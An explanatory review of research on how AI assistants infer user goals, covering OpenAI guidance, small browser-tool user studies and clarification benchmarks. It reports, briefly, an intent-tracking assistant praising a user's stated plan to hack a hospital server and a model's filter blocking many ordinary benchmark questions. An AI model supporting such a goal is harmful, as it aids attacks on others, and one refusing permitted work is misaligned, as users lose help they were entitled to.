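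OpenAI tells assistants that can take actions to be more cautious and to minimise any irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. This agrees with the arithmetic for the booking. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends offering to archive the emails instead, and showing the user a list before unsubscribing from anything. This makes mistakes less harmful, which changes the decision about whether to ask or act. For the walker, a guesthouse with free cancellation might reduce the cost of a mistake from 20 to 1.5, if they notice it before the deadline.

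OpenAI also wants the user and the assistant to agree on the limits of a larger task before it starts. If someone asks for a business trip to London, the assistant summarizes what it proposes to book, including a $4,000 spending limit and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and the user can correct any of it. A single confirmation covers several uncertainties, and REVOIR, which evaluates one question at a time, has no direct equivalent. OpenAI adds that too many trivial confirmations could teach people to approve everything automatically. Each needless question would then make the next one less useful, an effect that the worked example leaves out.

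On other points, the instructions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI tells models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. For "best time to visit Georgia", the average person may well want pleasant weather and open museums. An assistant that follows this advice will serve most people without questioning them, but it will misread the walker. The instructions don't specify how unusual a goal can be before the assistant should stop relying on the average, or how serious a mistake must be before a question is no longer trivial.

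OpenAI's advice on changing goals is similar. When an assistant can't easily tell a follow-up from a new subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier conversation as still relevant, using common sense and cues like the time between messages. This works well for a person who asks about June in one message and guesthouses in the next, but less well for the walker after an hour of reading about Armenia, when the assistant has to judge which parts of the old goal to keep.

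## User studies of browser tools that infer intent

The tests of REVOIR used language models to simulate users. Researchers have also built browser tools that guess what people want, and watched people use them. The tools are prototypes and the studies are small, with 5 to 22 participants. But the studies give evidence of how people react when they see a guess about their goal, which the calculations had to assume.

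### Drawing the guess as a tree

People researching a trip often bookmark pages. *IntentPrism* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser plug-in that uses a language model to infer from bookmarked pages, in real time, what the person is trying to do. It draws the inferred intents as a tree and highlights relevant passages on webpages. The aim is to help people sharpen vague intentions, stay focused and find passages they might have missed.

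Suppose the walker bookmarks a guide to Tbilisi, a list of Caucasian trails and a chart of monthly temperatures. The tree might have "visit Georgia" at the top, with "city sightseeing" and "good weather" as branches. The walker can see from the tree that the mountains are missing. Without it, they would see only the effects of this guess, such as a run of highlighted passages about museums, and would have to work out what had gone wrong. Checking a label of two or three words also takes much less time than checking a finished answer.

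Highlights are harder to check. The walker can see that the plug-in has wrongly highlighted a paragraph about museums, but a paragraph about snow that it missed looks like ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues report that, in a preliminary study with five people, IntentPrism showed promise for refining coarse intents and making searches more efficient, especially when people explored a subject in depth. Five people are too few to establish either benefit, but their request for several layers of intent is informative, since one goal often serves another. The walker wants to know about snow in order to choose a month, and to choose a month in order to plan a walk. A tool that records only one of these goals may be unhelpful even if it identifies that goal correctly.

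They also wanted a way to report inaccurate highlights. Showing people the inferred intent lets them notice a mistake, but to fix it they also need a way to tell the tool, and the tool has to revise its guess.

A search engine could show what it thinks a query means. *QUIDS* uses the results a system retrieved to write a short, plain-language description of what the system probably took the query to mean. Its descriptions scored better than those of earlier methods on automatic measures and in ratings by people and language models, but these tests do not show whether reading a description helps a searcher notice a misreading.

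### Asking about lasting preferences

Bookmarks show what interested someone but often not why, so InterQuest, a conversational search tool, asks the user. To design it, Mei, Wang and colleagues (*InterQuest*, 2025) first studied how people infer each other's interests. They split 18 people into pairs of strangers. One person in each pair said what they would want to know about each of six products, restaurants or tour groups. The other had to predict what their partner would want to know about six more, and could ask questions when unsure.

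Interests varied a lot. For the same yogurt, one person cared about ingredients, hygiene and flavour, while another cared about delivery speed, packaging and value for money. The guessers mostly reasoned from particular interests to a general preference and back. For example, one guesser concluded that their partner cared about food safety because the partner had asked about the ingredients of dark chocolate, safety reports on yogurt and the shelf life of coffee. The guessers were often unsure whether such a preference was real, or how far it extended.

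InterQuest has GPT-4o draw the same kind of conclusion from a person's past searches. For each one, it estimates its confidence in the content (whether the person has the preference) and in the scope (where the preference applies). It multiplies these to get p, the probability that the conclusion can be used, and then calculates the uncertainty:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5. Suppose InterQuest is 90% confident that the walker cares about safety information, but only 60% confident that this applies to foreign holidays. Multiplying the two gives a p of 0.54, so H is about 1. If it is 95% confident on both counts that they like small guesthouses, p is 0.90 and H is 0.46. If it is only 30% confident on both counts that they care about nightlife, p is 0.09 and H is 0.44. InterQuest would therefore ask about safety, which has the highest H. It gives its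 reason for asking, offers multiple-choice answers and lets the person add details.

InterQuest's method is a version of choosing questions by uncertainty, which can waste questions on things that don't affect the answer. InterQuest reduces this problem by considering only preferences that could apply to the current search, but it doesn't calculate whether the user's reply would change the results.

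Mei and colleagues then compared InterQuest with two other systems in a study of 18 participants, who each used all three. The simplest system gave the language model a list of past interests and chose question topics by a fixed rule. The second drew general conclusions, as InterQuest does, but chose question topics by the same fixed rule as the simplest. For each search, every system presented eight points of information, such as delivery speed or negative reviews, and participants could reject any they didn't want. They rejected an average of 1.16 with the simplest system, 0.74 with the second and 0.46 with InterQuest.

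Participants also judged the systems' conclusions, accepting 87.5% of InterQuest's and 57.6% of the second system's. The table shows what was wrong with the rest.

| Type of error | Fixed-rule questions | InterQuest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope too narrow | 26 | 6 | "Cares about hygiene in fast-food restaurants", when they care about it in all restaurants |
| Scope too broad | 15 | 8 | "Cares about shopping arrangements on all tours", when they care only on overseas tours |
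| Not a lasting preference | 13 | 3 | "Cares about the capacity of daily necessities", when they care only for thermos cups |
| Wrong scope altogether | 5 | 0 | "Cares about group size on domestic tours", when they care on small shared tours anywhere |
| Inaccurate wording | 2 | 1 | "Cares about performance and parameters", when they care only about performance |

About three-quarters of the errors in both systems were about scope, or how widely a preference applies. An assistant that has learned that altitude matters to the walker in Georgia would have the same trouble judging whether it still matters when they search for trips to Armenia or a beach holiday.

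The 87.5% partly reflects how the test worked. InterQuest had already asked participants about some of these preferences, so it would score well just by recording their replies. That is an advantage of asking, but the figure doesn't show how well InterQuest infers preferences it hasn't asked about. The participants were also searching for items the researchers had chosen, so a poor result mattered less to them than it would to someone spending their own money.

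Participants spent just under 10% of their time on InterQuest's questions, and 16 of the 18 found the frequency acceptable. They rated its questions as more natural than the fixed-rule ones, and the reasons for asking them as clearer, but were about equally willing to answer both. Some thought direct questions about the current task would have been more useful. Most also said they might sometimes not answer, such as when they were in a hurry or couldn't see what a question had to do with the task.

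### Suggestions that nobody asked for

InterQuest helps only after the user enters a query, while other tools offer proactive assistance, meaning help before the user asks for it. Suvarnapathaki, Kolavi and colleagues (2026) argue in the Microsoft Research paper *INLAY* that opening a sidebar and writing a prompt is too much effort for someone browsing casually, who may not have a clear goal to describe. Their tool, Inlay, puts suggestions on the page instead.

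After a page loads, Inlay extracts the main content, removes personal information and takes a screenshot. It then classifies the page, for example as an article or a shop, and asks GPT-4o for suggestions that suit that type of page. Each suggestion must be a way to compare, verify, explain, extract, predict or uncover something. A second call to a language model ranks the suggestions by usefulness and novelty and selects the best. Finally, Inlay looks for the part of the page most relevant to each suggestion and displays the suggestion there. On a product review, "Compare with competing models" might appear beside the specifications. The user can dismiss a suggestion, ignore it or delegate it to Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser.

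Inlay infers intent only from the page, so if the walker and someone planning a wine tour open the same guide to Georgia, it has the same information about both. It can infer what readers of that page tend to want, but not which kind of reader has opened it.

Twelve professionals who already used Copilot had a 5-minute tutorial and then browsed freely with Inlay for 20 minutes. They delegated 233 suggestions and dismissed 47, which Suvarnapathaki and colleagues take as a sign that people found the suggestions useful. In interviews, several participants said Inlay saved them effort, and one said it offered the logical next steps for their reading.

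A person can delegate a suggestion without having wanted it beforehand. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people clicked because the suggestions matched their goals or because any sensible button would have attracted clicks. The researchers acknowledge that novelty may also explain some of the use. The 233 delegations over 20 minutes amount to about one per person per minute, which seems more like trying out a feature than using it to get things done. Use increased during the session, from 65 interactions in the first quarter to 108 in the third, but 20 minutes is too short for novelty to wear off.

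The ratio also leaves out suggestions that people ignored, and ignoring an unhelpful suggestion takes less effort than dismissing it. People choose to delegate before they see what Copilot produces, so a delegation counts as a success in the log even if the result is unhelpful. For example, a walker might click on "Compare the best months to visit" and find that Copilot has compared them by hotel prices.

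Participants rated the statement "I felt in complete control of my browsing and decision-making process" 4.7 out of 5, the highest score on the questionnaire. The statement doesn't mention Inlay, and a person who ignored every suggestion could agree with it. The score is good evidence that Inlay didn't get in people's way, but not that it inferred their intent correctly.

Participants gave Inlay a much lower score, 2.9, for discovery, which measured whether it had encouraged them to explore information they would not have looked for on their own. Opinions varied widely. People on familiar sites found the suggestions obvious. One said they already knew which filters they wanted on Amazon, and another described the suggestions on a technical documentation page as "very expected and obvious stuff". People were more enthusiastic on unfamiliar subjects. A participant reading about mathematical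 theorems said Inlay offered a counterpoint they would not have found.

Suvarnapathaki and colleagues conclude that browser tools that infer intent may need to account for what each user already knows. People seemed to value suggestions most on subjects they knew least about, where they were also least able to tell whether a suggestion suited their purpose, so relying on users to catch mistakes may not work well.

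### Comparing activity with a stated intention

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the Intent Assistant, which asks people to state their intention and then infers whether they are following it. The tool is designed to reduce distraction during all kinds of computer use, including web browsing. A person types something like "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to make this more specific. Every two seconds, a language model compares the intention with a screenshot, the name of the current application and any web address, and gives the activity a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, the assistant displays a polite reminder and repeats it every 30 seconds until the person returns to the task, when it praises them.

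People can mark each notification as correct or incorrect. If they mark one as incorrect, the model works out why and adds a note to its instructions.

In a test on recorded computer sessions, the assistant classified 80.5% of moments correctly without the short opening dialogue or any feedback. Adding the dialogue raised this to 87.1%, and adding simulated feedback as well raised it to 87.8%. The researchers made these sessions by mixing recordings of two unrelated tasks, so the test didn't include people who had changed their minds.

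The three-week user study had 22 participants, all students or job seekers who reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. Each used three applications for a week at a time, in random order: one that only logged their activity, one that prompted them for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and the Intent Assistant.

Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the Intent Assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, according to the language model's scores. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions with the Intent Assistant (4.44 out of 5) than with the simple reminder (4.23). Their concentration ratings averaged 3.74 with the Intent Assistant, 3.34 with the simple reminder and 2.90 with logging only. So some of the benefit seems to come from stating an intention and being reminded of it, which requires no inference.

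The comparison with other applications makes this stronger evidence than Inlay's click counts. But the off-task figures come from the same scoring method that triggers the reminders. If the assistant wrongly flagged useful pages and people learned to avoid them, its measure of time off task would still fall. People's own ratings are a partial check, but they agreed only weakly with the model's. The correlation was −0.196, so one accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other.

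Participants marked 50 of the 161 notifications they rated (31.1%) as incorrect. The assistant's actual error rate may differ, because participants chose which notifications to rate. They might have bothered only when a reminder was annoyingly wrong or impressively right (one approving comment was "you caught me"). Participants also found the Intent Assistant more disruptive than either alternative, and some complained of having to make the same correction repeatedly.

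A searcher's stated intention can become out of date. If the walker types "plan a walking trip in Georgia" and then starts reading about Armenia, the assistant might treat this as a distraction and send them back. Bates's berrypickers change their goals because of what they read, so a tool that keeps them to the original goal could interrupt some of their most useful reading. The searcher could mark the reminder as incorrect or start a new session, but only after realising that their goal had changed.

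Choi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the stated intention was to hack into a hospital server. The assistant praised activity that served this intention and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction. It had read the intention correctly but had no way to judge whether it was a good one.

### Predicting the next step on the user's own computer

The Intent Assistant sends screenshots to a company's servers, and about half of the participants worried about privacy. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) presents a search assistant that keeps the data on the user's computer. It runs entirely within Firefox, where it records queries, clicks on search results and time spent on pages. Users can switch off the recording or delete the data.

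A small model uses this record to predict the person's next step, such as clicking the third result, going back to the list or typing a narrower query. A compact language model, also running in the browser, turns the prediction into advice. The assistant gives no advice when the small model predicts with high confidence that the person is just navigating, or when the prediction is very uncertain.

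It learns from the response to each suggestion:

θ_new = θ_old + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to step a in situation s. The feedback f is +1 if the person accepts the suggestion and −1 if they discard it, and α, set to 0.01, keeps each change to the settings small. Accepting a suggestion makes the model more likely to predict that step in similar situations, and discarding it makes that prediction less likely.

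Eighteen people used the extension for one week without suggestions and two weeks with them. They accepted 36.4% of the suggestions. Their queries grew from an average of 3.5 words to 4.1, and queries per session fell from 6.8 to 5.2. They rated the suggestions 6.1 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.9 for trust.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer interpret the shorter sessions as a gain in efficiency. That may be right, but they didn't measure whether people found what they were looking for. Sessions could also get shorter because people settled for something else, as when a walker who wanted to know about snow stops searching after a good answer about museums. Everyone also had the week without suggestions first, so sessions could have been shorter in the later weeks because people had different tasks.

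After adapting to each person, the model predicted 38.7% of their next steps, compared with 31.2% for the better of two generic models. But predicting a person's next step doesn't necessarily identify their goal. For example, the model could correctly predict that the walker will type a narrower query without showing whether they want to narrow it to snow or to guesthouses. Other experiments test more directly how well systems can infer goals from behaviour.

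### Small guesses and large ones

*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) presents WebSeek, a browser tool that offers help both on request and unprompted. It is designed for tasks such as comparing products, where people collect information from several pages. Users copy items from webpages into tables, which they can edit, combine or turn into charts. They can do all of this by hand or ask for help in a chat.

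WebSeek also makes two kinds of suggestions without being asked. When the user fills in the first rows of a table, it can suggest the next few in the table. For larger steps, such as joining two tables or making a chart, it shows suggestions in a side panel after the user has been idle for five seconds. It bases its suggestions on the open pages, the user's tables, the chat and the last 15 significant actions.

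Fifteen students used WebSeek to check a news story about Olympic medals and to choose a computer monitor within a budget. They spent 67% of their time working by hand. The table shows how they used the three kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Sessions in which people used it | Share of all help used | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2% | 61.5% | 4.53 |
| Completions within a table | 82.8% | 35.2% | 4.93 |
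| Suggestions in the side panel | 13.8% | 3.3% | 3.42 |

WebSeek's completions required only a small guess because the person had already shown what they wanted by entering a few rows. They could also check the proposed rows at a glance. One participant preferred this to describing the task in words because "I'm not sure it can get my meaning." The suggestions in the side panel required a guess about the whole task, and some participants called them trivial or said they didn't match their intent. One thought price was the most important thing to show in a chart and doubted that the AI would ever realise this.

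The panel's position may also have made it less popular. One participant said she never checked it while absorbed in her work, and suggested moving it closer. Because WebSeek generally puts small guesses in the table and large ones at the side, the study can't separate the effects of a guess's size and position. People with a clear plan also had little use for suggestions, even good ones.

Huang and Narechania report 97.2% accuracy for WebSeek's unrequested help, measured by whether each change WebSeek made matched its own description. Two data analysts made these judgments in a separate test in which a language model played the user. If WebSeek offered to sort monitors by screen size and then did so, that would count as correct, even if the user cared only about price.

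A study of a tool with a different design gives some support to the students' preference for doing things themselves. Orca is a browser that displays many pages side by side and lets people assign AI agents to some of them. Jiang and Xia (2026) tested it with eight people, who liked choosing what to delegate while keeping control of their sources.

### What it would take to count misreadings

These studies are good at showing how people respond when a tool displays a guess about what they want. They show that people will answer a reasonable number of questions, accept a small guess that they can check immediately, and ignore a panel that takes them away from their work. Logs and interviews from a dozen or so participants can be enough to show this.

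Measuring how often the guesses are wrong would require a different kind of study, in which researchers record each person's goal before the tool guesses and compare the two every time, even when the person ignores the guess. In the Intent Assistant study, people stated their goals in advance, but the assistant was given those goals and didn't have to infer them. In the WebSeek study, the researchers set the tasks. Inlay's participants browsed as they liked, and nobody recorded what they wanted before the suggestions appeared.

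The samples are also too small to detect misreadings that affect only a few people. Suppose a tool consistently misreads one person in 20. A random sample of 18 people would have a 40% chance of including no such person, and a sample of five would have a 77% chance. The actual samples weren't random. Most participants were students or came from universities, and Inlay's were professionals in technical or related jobs who already used an AI assistant. People who struggle to tell a computer what they want are probably rarer in these groups than among searchers in general.

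### When a guess changes the goal

A displayed guess can also influence what people want. In the InterQuest study, one participant said they hadn't considered some needs, such as ergonomic chairs, until they used the system. One of Inlay's users said they "hadn't really thought about the next step" before the tool offered some options. Both meant this as praise. Belkin's account also supports showing guesses, since people who don't know enough to specify a need may recognise it when they see it.

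The same process can lead someone away from what they wanted. If the walker's tree shows "a city break in Georgia", they may start reading about museums because the idea is plausible and accepting it takes no further effort. They might be happy with this, or they might remember in July that they had wanted to see the mountains. Either way, the tool's guess will look correct because the walker's behaviour now matches it.

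Suggestions can affect people who don't click on them. Some of WebSeek's users read a suggestion in the side panel and then did the same thing, or something similar, by hand. One said he saw a suggestion but "subconsciously did it manually anyway". Another said that suggestions made him think about what to do next even when they didn't fit the task. So the panel probably had more influence than its 3.3% share of the help used would indicate. These remarks come from interviews, and nobody tested what the participants would have done without the panel.

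An assistant that learns from clicks can become too confident about what a user wants if it underestimates how much its own suggestions influence those clicks. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for sightseeing and walking, and displays "city sightseeing". If it assumes that a sightseer would click on this 60% of the time and a walker only 10%, each click multiplies the odds of sightseeing by six, and two clicks raise the probability to 97%. But if a walker would actually click 30% of the time, because the suggestion is there and looks sensible, each click should only double the odds, and the probability after two clicks should be only 80%.

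The search assistant that runs in Firefox could have this problem, because it treats each accepted suggestion as a reason to predict the same step again. The problem could also affect the measured accuracy. Zerhoudi and Granitzer tested their model's predictions on the last fifth of each person's actions during the weeks with suggestions. The assistant wrote those suggestions to guide people through the step it had predicted, so people who followed them made the prediction come true. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from this.

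When Mei and colleagues asked what would worry people if InterQuest gradually built up a profile of their interests, 13 of the 18 participants mentioned manipulation, such as recommendations that subtly influenced them or reinforced what they already believed. Ten mentioned a data breach. A tool can also steer users without anyone intending it, because displaying a wrong guess about a user's goal can change that goal.

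To measure how a tool's guess affects people's choices, researchers could ask people to describe their goals in detail, then randomly show them an accurate guess, a plausible but wrong one or none at all. They would then compare people's choices with their original descriptions, and ask participants some days later whether they were satisfied. The follow-up would help distinguish people who changed their goals because they learned something useful from those who just accepted the guess. None of the five larger studies, of InterQuest, Inlay, the Intent Assistant, the Firefox assistant and WebSeek, included a test like this.

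## Benchmarks that hide part of the user's goal from the assistant

Few of the user studies recorded what people wanted before the tool tried to infer it. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by writing a complete goal for an imaginary user. They delete part of the goal and give the assistant the rest. The assistant can usually search the web and question a simulated user, which replies using the deleted part. The designers then compare the assistant's answer with the original goal.

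For the walker, the full goal might be a week on the high paths of the Caucasus in June. The assistant would see only "best time to visit Georgia", and the simulated user would mention walking only if the assistant asked what the trip was for. An assistant that recommended May for the museums would fail, even if its advice about museums was good. Designers can run this test with hundreds of goals and a dozen models, which would be very expensive with human users. But the scores depend on which goals the designers include, which details they delete and how they make the simulated user behave.

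### Questions with a famous wrong answer

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, contains 210 questions about things that are easy to mistake for something better known. For each question, an annotator picked an obscure target and a popular look-alike, then described the target using only the features the two share. One question pairs Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, with baseball. It describes a sport in which two sides alternate between offence and defence, players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 mph, and defenders try to intercept it in the air.

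The simulated user has the details that distinguish the two. The projectile is a plastic puck, players hit it with a long, whip-like rod, and defenders block it with wooden boards. The user replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". An assistant could rule out baseball with one question by asking whether the players hit a ball.

Deng and colleagues tested 17 models, giving each up to 10 rounds per question to search, ask or answer. The best, GPT-5, got 13.73% right. When the researchers gave eight of the models all the hidden details at the start, OpenAI's o3 got 71.50% and GPT-5 got 67.88%. So the models could usually find the answer once they had the details, but they rarely obtained them. The table shows GPT-5's results under different conditions.

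| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 7.62% |
| Search | 9.52% |
| Search and yes/no questions | 13.73% |
| Yes/no questions without search | 25.24% |
| Search and questions with free-form replies | 25.71% |
| All the hidden details from the start | 67.88% |

GPT-5 did better when it could only ask the user questions than when it could also search. This is probably because it searched instead of asking, and no search could reveal which sport the user had in mind.

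Deng and colleagues also tested models on a subset of 50 tasks while requiring them to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. When GPT-5 could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than two per task and scored between 14% and 20%, depending on how many rounds it had. When it had to ask at least eight, it scored 40%. Other models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 scored at most 8% when it could choose and at most 18% when it had to ask a minimum number, and GPT-4o-mini didn't improve at all.

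These results for 2025 models are little evidence of what the best current ones can do. At the time, commercial products scored low too, as well as the researchers' own test software. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 6.67% on the benchmark, and ByteDance's Doubao Deep Search scored 10%.

### Ambiguities along a chain of searches

InteractComp puts the ambiguity in the opening question. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which spreads ambiguities along a chain of searches, so misreading one step can spoil all the later ones. The benchmark has 211 tasks, mainly constructed in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities of four types.

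| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: several things fit the description | 176 | A games company has two titles that "won an award" |
| Factual error: the user has something wrong | 125 | The user gives a country a nickname that no country has |
| Version: the description fits several dates or versions | 109 | A footballer came on as a substitute in two matches that spring |
| Criteria: the standard of comparison is unclear | 53 | The "top three beer festivals" could be the world's or China's |

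"Georgia" would count as an entity ambiguity. The walker's reason for going wouldn't fit any of the four types, because Tao and colleagues left differences in personal preference for later work.

In one task, the user asks where a footballer was born. He was replaced by a Chinese substitute in a Chinese Super League match in March or April. The substitute had a trial in 2013 with a team from the city where a certain country's government sits. The user says that country is known as the "Land of Hajimi".

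The assistant works through this in four steps:

1. It has to identify the country. No country has this nickname, so searching finds nothing. If the assistant asks, the user admits to misremembering and says it was the "Land of Windmills", which is the Netherlands.
2. It has to find the player who had the trial. The request is clear, and a search leads to Wang Chu.
3. It has to find the man he replaced. Wang Chu came on twice in those months, once for Wang Gang and once for Cao Yongjing. If the assistant asks which match, the user says it was on 8 April 2018, which makes it Cao Yongjing.
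4. It has to look up where Cao Yongjing was born, which is Chongqing.

If the assistant answers "Wang Gang" at step 3, the simulated user replies "wrong" and the run ends. A real user would probably not know the name was wrong, since they are asking partly to find out who the man was. The assistant would then find Wang Gang's birthplace and could report it with an accurate citation.

### What a hint changes

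Tao and colleagues tested 11 models with two sets of instructions. Even the neutral set includes an instruction to ask the user if searching can't identify a single answer. The guided set adds a strong hint that the questions often replace names with vague descriptions on purpose, and that a model should ask whenever two candidates fit.

Without the hint, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best, completing 43.1% of tasks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. With the ambiguities removed, Doubao's score rose to 71.4% and Gemini's to 81.0%. Ambiguity therefore accounts for about half of Doubao's failures and two-thirds of Gemini's.

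Tao and colleagues use F1, which combines recall and precision, to measure how well models detect ambiguity. Recall is the share of ambiguous steps at which the model asks about the right thing. Precision is the number of those correct questions divided by the total number of correct questions and needless questions at clear steps.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model asks the right question at 30 of 100 ambiguous steps and asks needlessly at 5 clear ones. Its recall is 30% and its precision is 30/35, or 86%. Its F1 is 44%, below the ordinary average of 58%, because F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers. High precision therefore can't make up for missing most of the ambiguities.

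The table gives averages for the ten models with valid results under both sets of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is missing because its usage-policy filter blocked too many of the questions.

| Measure | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity detection (F1) | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| Steps passed | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| Tasks completed | 28.6% | 33.7% |

The hint made models much better at noticing ambiguity, but it raised their task completion rate by only about 5 percentage points. One reason is that a model must get every step right to complete a task, so noticing one more ambiguity often isn't enough. The effect varied by model. Gemini rose to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and completed slightly fewer tasks than it did without the hint.

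### Knowing when to ask and asking well

DiscoBench has separate measures for failing to ask and for asking about the wrong thing. Besides F1, Tao and colleagues report how often a model's questions address the real ambiguity, counting only the steps where it asks. They also report how often it asks the right question and then gets the step right.

Without the hint, Qwen3.6-Max had an F1 of only 16%, because it almost never asked questions. When it did ask, 94.7% of its questions were on target, and it then passed the step 89.5% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 78.6% of its questions were on target, and it passed the step 60.7% of the time.

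Qwen asked fewer than 20 questions in the whole test, and may have asked only where the ambiguity was obvious, which would make its questions look better than they were. But with the hint it asked six times as often, and 90.8% of its questions were still on target. So it seems Qwen could ask good questions much more often than it did without the hint.

The 2025 models show a similar split. Deng and colleagues found that in 70.5% of GPT-5's failures on InteractComp, it answered after asking little or nothing. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, it searched and asked questions but still settled on the wrong candidate. In one attempt at the Hornussen question, an assistant asked four questions and ran three searches, all about things like pucks, sticks and ice. It answered "ice hockey" with a stated confidence of 75 out of 100.

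Models that ask too few questions need a different remedy from models that ask poor ones. Telling a model to ask more helps if it already asks good questions. GPT-4o-mini asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5 on the same 50 InteractComp tasks, but only 21.5% of them were useful, compared with 38.1% of GPT-5's.

More reasoning may help some models notice ambiguity. When Tao and colleagues raised Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of ambiguities it detected rose from 37.2% to 47.3%. In REVOIR's tests, by contrast, small models asked less when they reasoned more. DiscoBench instructs models to check before every action whether they have enough information, which may direct the extra reasoning towards deciding whether to ask.

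### Does asking explain the success?

Tao and colleagues also compared how nine of the models handled 146 ambiguous steps that all nine had reached. Models that searched and then asked passed the step 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed after three searches or fewer passed 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three passed 51.9%. If these rates held at every step, a model that always guessed would pass three ambiguous steps in a row about 18% of the time, compared with about 81% for one that searched and asked.

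Tao and colleagues think that a model which keeps searching has often noticed several candidates but failed to ask the user about them. That is plausible, but each model chose what to do at each step, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. Models probably search more when a step is hard, and would do worse at hard steps anyway. The gap between a few searches and many is under 5 points, which differences in difficulty could easily explain. Both rates are also close to the 50% expected from picking at random between two candidates.

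The gap of about 40 points between asking and guessing is harder to dismiss, though it partly results from the test's design, which ensures that a single clue from the user settles each ambiguity. Deng and colleagues' experiment, which forced models to ask, is better evidence of cause and effect because the same model attempted the same questions under different rules. A similar experiment on DiscoBench would randomly assign the model to ask or guess at each ambiguous step.

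### Preferences that emerge slowly

In both benchmarks, the user has one fact that determines the right answer. Someone planning a trip usually has several preferences and may only hint at them. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o play a traveller who starts by giving only the outline of a trip. If the assistant asks about flights, a traveller who wants a direct one might say that their schedule is packed and that they like to spend as little time as possible in transit. The assistant has to infer the preference for a direct flight. If several turns pass without progress, the traveller volunteers a preference.

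The assistant then chooses from a list of flights, hotels, restaurants and so on, only a few of which meet all the traveller's preferences. On average, the choices of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, fully matched what the user wanted about 20% of the time. None uncovered more than 27% of the preferences by asking. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because models often repeated themselves or went off topic.

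Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences, but GPT-4o got the highest score. Uncovering preferences and using them are therefore separate skills, and an assistant needs both. When Qian and colleagues let models suggest several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1 because its suggestions covered more possibilities. It didn't understand the traveller any better, and it uncovered only about half as many preferences as before.

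### Research reports

Search agents that write long reports have more time to make mistakes. For *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 100 detailed research requests, each with a reference report, and shortened the requests by 10% to 90%. Seven models wrote reports from the shortened requests, first on their own and then with up to five chances to question a simulated user. The user had the reference report and replied with general guidance about what to cover. Feng and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 100 by averaging five measures of how closely it matched the reference report or covered the points in the original request.

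Being able to ask questions raised the average score by 6.39 points, from about 69 to 76. It improved 74.4% of reports and made 19.9% worse, though some of those changes may be due to chance, since the same model can write quite different reports on two attempts. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help more. Grok 4.1 Fast gained about 8 points with about one round of questions per report, while Qwen3-235B gained under 6 points with about three. For the two models tested at separate stages, asking during planning helped more than asking during research or writing.

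The simulated user in this test had seen the reference report that the researchers used for scoring, so its replies could steer the assistant towards that report. Feng and colleagues found very little copied wording in the replies, but a reply can guide the assistant without quoting the report. They also describe the reference report as only one of several reasonable responses to the request, so some of the gain comes from learning which one the researchers used.

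*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removes information from benchmark questions based on what real users leave out. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the first and final versions of each question. In 176 pairs, the final version had information that the first lacked. Of these first versions, 45% lacked limits such as a time or place, 37% lacked precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and did not provide a simulated user who could supply it.

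When the question left out part of what the user wanted, the three agents tested, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, wrote reports that met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The agents' searches used fewer words from the question and more that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had read. This suggests that they filled the gaps from what they had learned in training, which checking the citations would not reveal.

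The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, as OpenAI recommends in some cases. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption had lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the worst omissions, which would make stating assumptions look harmful even if it wasn't. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, that a wrong guess is easier to notice.

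### More recent agents

Studies from late 2026 suggest that agents still ask too few clarifying questions. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) tests agents that use websites for someone whose surroundings they see in first-person images. The paper reviews 78 runs in which four models chose the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request were still possible. In only three runs, the agent had already received a reply that settled which reading was meant.

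These agents mostly guessed well, and a test that scored only the final result would have counted their correct guesses as understanding. This is a reason to doubt high scores on tests that don't record how the agent reached its choice.

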